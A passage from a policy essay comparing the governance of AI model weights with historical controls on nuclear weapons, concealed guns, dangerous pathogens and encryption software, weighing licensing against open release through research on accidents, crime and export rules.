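Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and often fail to do what a rational leader would want. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he searched the records of the American military, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would, and found a long series of near misses.

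During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm set off warnings at nearby airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the system wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal for an actual attack and ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

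The danger came from a safety system that behaved in a way its designers had not foreseen, although nobody at either base was reckless or disloyal. This is Sagan's most important evidence against simply trusting careful people. He also argued that officers may favour attacking a rival before it becomes too strong, and that organisations tend to hide their mistakes or explain them away, which stops them from learning.

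Waltz and Sagan set out their disagreement in a joint book in 1995 and continued it in later editions. Waltz could point out that none of the accidents had led to a nuclear war, though Sagan could answer that this might be luck. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and the two countries fought for weeks. The fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted, but a simple reading of his theory implies that it should not have started.

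The evidence can't settle the argument between Sagan and Waltz, because there has been only one nuclear age and it has not ended. Sagan seems to have the stronger case on safety, since he documents what went wrong inside real organisations, while Waltz has to infer from the absence of a nuclear war that deterrence prevented one.

Waltz's argument offers little support for open weights because it requires attackers whom the victim can identify and who have something to lose. A government that launches a missile can usually be identified and has cities to protect, but an extortion gang hides its identity, and someone who releases a pathogen may be willing to die. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same distinction in their own strategy. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter a superpower from seeking dominance through AI, but they want to deal with terrorists by denying them the capability.

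A more modest idea from Waltz does carry over to AI, which is that controllers need not be especially virtuous if others can identify them and punish them for doing harm. This applies better to a few AI companies than to millions of anonymous users. It is also a reason to prefer several controllers to one, because a single company or government with an unmatched model would have nobody to fear.

Sagan's evidence applies to licensed companies too. Strangers got into Mythos on its first day, and Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. Sagan found similar ordinary failures in an organisation with far more at stake. But his evidence doesn't support open release either, because if every holder has accidents, more holders will usually mean more accidents.

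Sagan's work is most useful for judging how to supervise the holders. The American proposal for embedded examiners fits his work well because the proposal doesn't assume that a company will notice or report its own mistakes. The call for "layers of redundancy" fits less well. In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan warned that extra layers can make an organisation less safe. The layers may share a hidden weakness, or staff may relax because they expect somebody else to catch a problem. Each additional guard is also another person who might be a thief. If an AI company puts three filters in front of a model and all three miss the same kind of request, it may get much less than three times the protection. Its staff may also check less carefully because there are three filters.

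### Gusterson and the responsible few

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had spent years studying American weapons scientists, thought that the debate about proliferation rested on a prejudice. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), he examined four reasons that Western politicians, journalists and experts gave for keeping the bomb from poorer countries. These countries supposedly couldn't afford it, couldn't reliably deter one another, lacked the technical skill to keep it safe, and had governments too immature to be trusted with it.

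Gusterson argued that each complaint also applied to the countries making it. The United States had spent enormous sums on weapons while many of its own people were poor. American and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond to some attacks, although such short warning was supposed to be the special danger of hostile neighbours such as India and Pakistan. American forces had a long record of accidents, and the United States was the only country that had ever used nuclear weapons in war. He concluded that defenders of the established order presented the weapons as safe in Western hands and dangerous in others, and that this helped to justify what Indian officials called "nuclear apartheid".

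The text of the treaty doesn't quite support this charge. It defines the five weapon states by the date of their first tests, not by their character. A defender of the treaty can say that the world had five nuclear powers in 1968 and that five were safer than twenty-five, whichever states they were. Supporters of AI licensing can make the same argument about numbers.

But governments have not kept to that argument. In 2005 the United States agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade with India, although India had built its bombs outside the treaty. Their joint statement described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". So an order that began with a cut-off date came to include judgements about which states were responsible, and the most powerful nuclear state strongly influenced those judgements. Gusterson had described this way of thinking in 1999.

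The American export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 came closer to his description than the treaty does, because they excluded people by nationality, regardless of their work or record. Nationality is a very poor guide to whether somebody will attack a hospital, though a government can give reasons for using it, such as being able to prosecute its own citizens more easily.

Gusterson distinguished between excluding others from the bomb, letting them participate and renouncing it. He objected mainly to justifying exclusion with claims of superior character. Somebody could defend exclusion more honestly as a matter of power, or as a way to keep the number of holders small. In the dispute over AI, licensing corresponds to exclusion and open weights to participation. Renunciation would mean that nobody builds the most dangerous models, including the companies and governments that would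 otherwise be trusted with them. This would avoid Gusterson's objection but give up whatever those models could do for hospitals.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has one advantage over AI licensing that the treaty's critics tend to overlook. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons agreed to do so, and in return they got civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons either. A contractor at a rural clinic has not agreed to AI licensing. A licensing law could offer people like him a similar bargain, for example by requiring licensed companies to find and repair flaws in hospital software without charge. The law would need to set a deadline for that work. The treaty set none for disarmament, and all five recognised weapon states still have their weapons.

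## The comparisons with guns, pathogens and encryption

Guns, dangerous pathogens and encryption software all have ordinary lawful users, as AI models do, whereas hardly any private person has a use for a nuclear weapon. Since the 1990s, most US states have made it easier to carry a gun in public, while the federal government has tightened access to pathogens and dropped most of its controls on encryption. Researchers have measured some of the results, so these cases are better evidence than a thought experiment, as long as the technology resembles AI in the relevant respect.

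### Guns and the armed bystander

Altman told Levy in 2015 that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. Supporters of gun ownership make much the same claim about armed citizens. A robber who thinks any passer-by might have a gun has a reason not to rob anyone. If people carry concealed guns, he can't tell who is armed, so even unarmed people get some protection.

American states have tested this claim on a large scale. In 1979, most either banned people from carrying concealed guns or gave permits only to those who could show a particular need. Most later adopted "right-to-carry" laws, under which officials must give a permit to nearly any applicant who may legally have a gun. Since 2013, 29 states have dropped the permit requirement. These laws mostly don't change who may own a gun, but they do change how many people carry one in public, which makes them a good test of deterrence.

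*Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (Lott and Mustard, 1997) compared crime in American counties from 1977 to 1992 and found that laws granting a right to carry concealed handguns deterred violent crime. It estimated that if the states without such laws had adopted them in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders and more than 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year.

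Other researchers disagreed about whether this was right. In December 2004 a National Research Council committee of 16 experts reported finding no credible evidence that right-to-carry laws either raise or lower violent crime. *Firearms and Violence* (2005), the committee's report, explains that small changes to the statistical model or the addition of more recent years could change the answer. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, thought the laws did seem to reduce murder, but the other 15 disagreed.

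Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, had 14 more years of data and used a method called synthetic control. They compared each state that adopted a right-to-carry law with a weighted average of states that had no such law at the time, say 60 per cent one state and 40 per cent another. They chose the weights so that the average's violent crime rate had closely matched the adopting state's before the law, then used its later rate to estimate what would have happened without the law. Across 33 states, violent crime after ten years was on average 13 to 15 per cent higher than these estimates. Murder was also higher than estimated, but chance could explain the difference.

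A cruder comparison makes the laws look much worse. From 1977 to 2014, violent crime fell by 42 per cent in the states that did not adopt them and by only 4 per cent in those that did. Accounting only for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends roughly halves that gap, so a good part of it was not due to the laws.

RAND, an American research organisation that has reviewed gun policy studies for a decade, at first called the evidence that right-to-carry laws cause harm "limited". After newer studies appeared, RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the conclusion that these laws increase firearm violence. The final planned edition of the review, published in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. According to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually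 reveals*, this edition gives the same rating to the evidence that right-to-carry laws raise both homicide and violent crime overall.

An article for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, disputed this, arguing that 25 years of research had failed to resolve the issue. States don't adopt gun laws at random, which does make the laws' effects hard to isolate. But the recent studies mostly find effects in the same direction, and none of the big reviews supports the claim that more armed citizens mean less violent crime.

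### How well-meaning owners add to the harm

The permit holders in these studies were mostly law-abiding, which makes the result relevant to AI. *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) found that right-to-carry laws raised violent crime by about 20 per cent in American cities with more than 250,000 people. Gun thefts rose by about 50 per cent, since a gun in a parked car is easy to steal, and the share of violent crimes that the police solved fell by 9 per cent. The researchers estimate that these two effects explain at least 30 per cent of the rise in violence, so a good deal of the harm came from people who never held a permit.

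Removing the permit requirement seems to add to the problem. Susan Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026) used monthly crime figures from thousands of police agencies to study 11 states that stopped requiring a permit between 2015 and 2019. Violent crime rose by about 7 per cent within a year. Parker explains in *Guns in Public* that assaults with guns rose by about 12 per cent while assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, as one would expect if the change in the law was responsible. Her study covers only the first year, and mostly rural states with less gun violence than average.

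Parker also found that arrests for weapons offenses fell by more than 20 per cent, partly because some of the conduct had become legal and partly because officers had trouble telling lawful carriers from unlawful ones. Under a permit system, carrying a gun without a permit is a warning sign, but police lose that sign when nobody needs a permit. Similarly, if anyone may download the hospital model's open weights, an investigator learns nothing from finding them on a suspect's computer.

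The theft figures suggest that trusted access is also vulnerable to theft, although a company can disable a stolen login, which nobody can do with a stolen gun.

Hidden protection does sometimes deter criminals. Donohue and colleagues mention Lojack, a concealed transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Car theft fell where drivers began to use it, apparently because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. But unlike a gun, a Lojack is of little use to a thief and can't be used to shoot someone in a quarrel.

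In this respect the hospital model, at its best, is more like Lojack than a gun. A gun protects its owner by threatening or wounding an attacker, but it doesn't make the owner harder to wound. The hospital model finds a flaw that somebody can then repair, and the repair works against every later attacker, including one who is reckless or on another continent. The defender doesn't have to be present, judge the situation correctly or win a fight. Repairs can go wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals, but the company's engineers could withdraw the update within hours.

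Deterrence carries over badly from guns to computer crime. A robber who meets one armed victim may die, but an extortion gang can attack a thousand hospitals from a safe distance and lose nothing when 990 of them are secure. The comparison with guns therefore gives little support to Altman's picture of good AIs restraining bad ones. This objection doesn't apply to repairing security flaws, which doesn't depend on frightening the gang.

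The harm that gun restrictions do to people who would have used guns in self-defence is harder to measure. Donohue and colleagues cite a five-year American survey in which victims did not use a gun in defence in 99.2 per cent of violent crimes. The National Research Council, however, found that estimates of how often people use guns defensively differed by a factor of 20 or more. The evidence on AI has the same gap, because nobody has counted the attacks that excluded defenders would have prevented if they had been given access.

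The gun research helps supporters of restriction answer the argument that equipping more people must make everyone safer because most people mean well. There is also some evidence for licensing. RAND has become more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicide, though Napoletano describes that evidence as limited. But these findings are a weak reason to deny the clinic's contractor a tool for repairing software.

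### The licence to handle anthrax

American law already has something close to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues considered for AI. Anyone who wants to work with the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus or one of several dozen other listed organisms and toxins needs clearance under the Federal Select Agent Program. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a designated official at the laboratory requests access for the applicant, the Justice Department issues an identifying number, and the applicant's form and fingerprints go to an FBI unit that assesses the risk of bioterrorism.

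The program can refuse people who have a felony conviction or are under indictment, use illegal drugs, or have spent time in a mental institution against their will. The most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, have stricter rules, which *Trimming tiers* sets out. Laboratories that hold them must have at least three security barriers, and guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they do. Staff must also report changes in their own lives or their colleagues' behaviour that might make someone unsuitable for the work.

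The program licenses only work with particular organisms, so a student can grow yeast without an FBI check. This is a useful precedent for restricting AI by dangerous ability rather than by size, and it shows that a democracy can run such a system for more than twenty years without extending it to every laboratory.

But a list only works against things someone thought to include. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the program for covering only whole genomes and not shorter pieces of dangerous genetic material. Some listed toxins are also easy to get elsewhere. In 2013 two Americans separately sent President Obama letters containing ricin they had made from castor beans.

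### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two American senators. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, at least 22 people became infected and five died. Doctors gave antibiotics to at least 30,000 people who might have inhaled spores, and dozens of buildings needed decontamination.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He had helped the FBI analyse the evidence early in the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A scientific panel concluded in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist,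 Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him millions of dollars in a settlement.

If the FBI was right, the case badly undermines the view that vetting makes people trustworthy. Ivins worked in biodefence, and his job gave him both his access and his skill. He had no criminal record for a background check to find. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later judged that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him from a security clearance, but nobody with the power to refuse it had put the facts together. The duty of Tier 1 staff to report on themselves and each other is a response to this kind of failure, though it depends on colleagues being willing to report a friend.

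A better inventory could not have solved the problem either. A guard can weigh plutonium, and the pharmacist in the morphine example can count vials, but bacteria multiply, so someone can take a drop from a flask and grow it elsewhere while the flask looks much the same. In this respect pathogens resemble model weights more than uranium does.

Licensed laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax spores to other laboratories for about a decade. This happened because its staff thought they had killed the spores.

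Even so, the anthrax letters support keeping the number of holders small and monitoring them after they have passed their checks. They don't support open access, because if one authorised scientist could do this much harm, giving the same material to everyone who wanted it would presumably have done more. An AI company could likewise record what its own staff do with unreleased models, since their access is much like Ivins's.

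### What the rules cost research

Congress tightened the law on pathogens in 2001 and 2002, and scientists soon complained that it would hold back research. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, that the rules could hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

In 2010 *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, tested this by counting scientific papers. After 2002 researchers published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, and more new scientists entered the field, but each paper cost much more. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3, and Ebola papers from 14 to 6. Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, told CMU Portugal that the cost of such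 research had risen about two- to fivefold. The laws had also restricted collaboration with foreign scientists.

Increased funding explains how the number of papers could rise while each dollar produced fewer of them. The Combating Terrorism Center says the main government funder of biodefence research increased its spending from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year. If the anthrax budget had grown by the same factor of eight, and each dollar produced 3/17 as many papers, the number of papers would still have risen by about 40 per cent.

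But the extra money may itself explain some of the loss. When a field's budget grows so quickly, laboratories spend a lot of it on buildings and equipment, and the additional projects may be less promising than the first ones. Papers are also a poor measure of protection, since an effective vaccine may produce fewer papers than a dozen minor studies. So the rules probably made research more expensive, but the fall from 17 papers to 3 is too large an estimate of their effect.

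The government responded to an attack that it blamed on a biodefence scientist by funding many more of them. This may have been right, because the country needed the vaccines, but it also increased the number of insiders. Supporters of AI resilience face the same trade-off if they want thousands of experts to test what a dangerous model can do.

Overall, the comparison favours restriction for AI models that could help make pathogens, because the United States has kept its pathogen research going under licensing. That took large amounts of public money, which an AI licensing law wouldn't automatically provide. The comparison is much weaker for the hospital model, because a large share of the people who could repair hospital software would never get through a similar process or wouldn't bother to start it.

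### When encryption was a munition

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required an arms-export licence, though Americans could use it within the country. Officials rightly feared that, without these controls, some criminals and hostile governments would use encryption to keep secrets from them.

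In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Somebody posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so a reader in Europe could buy it and scan the pages. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that protesters also wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm.

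Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules more directly. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, so in 1995 he sued, arguing that source code is speech. A federal judge agreed, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before it did. From January 2000, companies could export most encryption products after a single technical review, and programmers could put their source code online if they notified the government.

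The Bernstein case never reached a final ruling, although people often say that the courts struck down the export controls on encryption. Lost sales probably mattered as much as the case, because foreign companies could sell strong encryption that American companies were not allowed to export.

In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with a spare key. Two government agencies would each hold half of that key. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and still use the encryption, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

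### Why encryption mostly protected people

The strength of a well-designed cipher depends mainly on the length of its key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but makes almost no difference to the legitimate user. For years the government allowed easy export only of products with 40-bit keys. There are 2^40 such keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a trillion keys a second could try them all in about a second. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, and the same computer would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all.

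Few technologies favour defence as heavily as encryption does. When everyone gets stronger encryption, attackers who want to read other people's messages lose much more than they gain. That is why encryption could become, as Kapoor and Narayanan write, the foundation of online shopping and banking.

The restrictions also left the government's own citizens less safe for years after the law changed. Software makers had to build weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and much of it was still there in 2015, fifteen years after the government had abandoned the control. That year, researchers found that they could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption, then break a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

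Access to encryption alone did not protect people quickly, though. Encrypted pages did not make up more than half of those loaded in Firefox until early 2017. Making encryption free and automatic eventually helped, notably through Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began giving websites the necessary certificates in 2015. Most people whose bank details are protected by encryption have never chosen a cipher. Similarly, publishing a good AI tool may do less for a rural clinic than building it into software the clinic already uses.

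Criminals do plan crimes in encrypted messages, and extortion gangs use encryption to lock hospitals' files. But a gang could write its own encryption program from a textbook, so keeping strong encryption out of commercial products would not have stopped it. In the terms of Commey's model, nearly every serious attacker had an immediate substitute, and the controls delayed ordinary customers instead. Officials now seem to agree. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised people to use encrypted messaging.

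### How far the encryption case carries over

The failure of the export controls is a good precedent for AI, because model weights are also files, and copies will spread at least as easily as Zimmermann's program did. The legal argument is less certain to apply. A court might treat weights differently from Bernstein's source code, because other mathematicians could read his code and nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers in the same way.

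Encryption's good outcome carries over to AI only in part. A general-purpose model can carry out attacks as well as prevent them, whereas a cipher does one thing and can't be used to find victims. AI also has no equivalent of the extra key bit, an easy step by which every defender can make an attacker's job impossible. The closest equivalent is using AI to find and repair software flaws, or to prove mathematically that a program has none of a certain kind. That may one day make some software nearly as secure as a good cipher, but hospitals would still have to replace the programs they run now. Nobody knows of anything similar in biology.

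Kapoor and Narayanan give another example from the same decade, about information rather than software. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that at first would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that became law punished only people who knowingly helped a crime. This is a good model for instructions that could kill a few people, since the police can still arrest somebody. For instructions that could cause a pandemic, waiting until someone knowingly helps a crime may be too late.

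### Choosing a comparison

Howard objects to calling the copying of models "proliferation", because people associate that word with nuclear weapons and call the copying of other software "installing" or "sharing". He is right that "proliferation" suggests a conclusion, but so does "sharing", which brings to mind something nobody fears, such as a free web server. Either side can prejudge the dispute by its choice of words, so it is better to compare the technologies feature by feature.

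| | Scarcity | Ease of copying | Defensive value | Worst single harm | Tracing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very scarce, because of the material | Each bomb needs its own material | The threat of retaliation | The loss of a city, or of many in a war | Usually possible if a state fires a missile |
| Guns | Common in the United States | Somebody has to make each one | Threatens or wounds an attacker | Dozens of deaths | Often possible, because the user is nearby |
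| Pathogens | Some live in nature, others only in laboratories | They multiply, but growing them takes skill | Research on vaccines and treatments, mostly by specialists | Possibly millions of deaths | Hard; the FBI took nearly seven years over the anthrax letters |
| Encryption | None | Free and immediate | Very high, and mostly automatic | Indirect, such as hiding a plot | Harder, because it hides what people write |
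| AI models | The newest are scarce, older equivalents are not | Free for anyone who has the weights | High for software, lower for biology | From a fraud to, perhaps, a pandemic | Feasible with hosted access, hard with downloaded weights |

AI has no close match in the table. It is as easy to copy as encryption, its worst possible harm may approach that of a pathogen, and its defensive value depends on what people use it for. Most of the entries for AI also depend on the model and whether its weights are public. A comparison that fits a hosted model with knowledge of virology may therefore not fit a published model that checks code.

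The table suggests judging any weapons comparison by whether the AI model in question shares the feature that produced the result in the original case. Nuclear controls worked because the material is scarce. The chips for training the newest models are also scarce, but a file on a laptop is not. Armed citizens failed to reduce crime partly because guns work by threat and are easy to steal, neither of which is true of a repair to hospital software. Encryption was safe to release because it helps defenders far more than attackers. Anyone who cites it in favour of publishing a model has to show that the same is true of that model, including any information it can provide about viruses.
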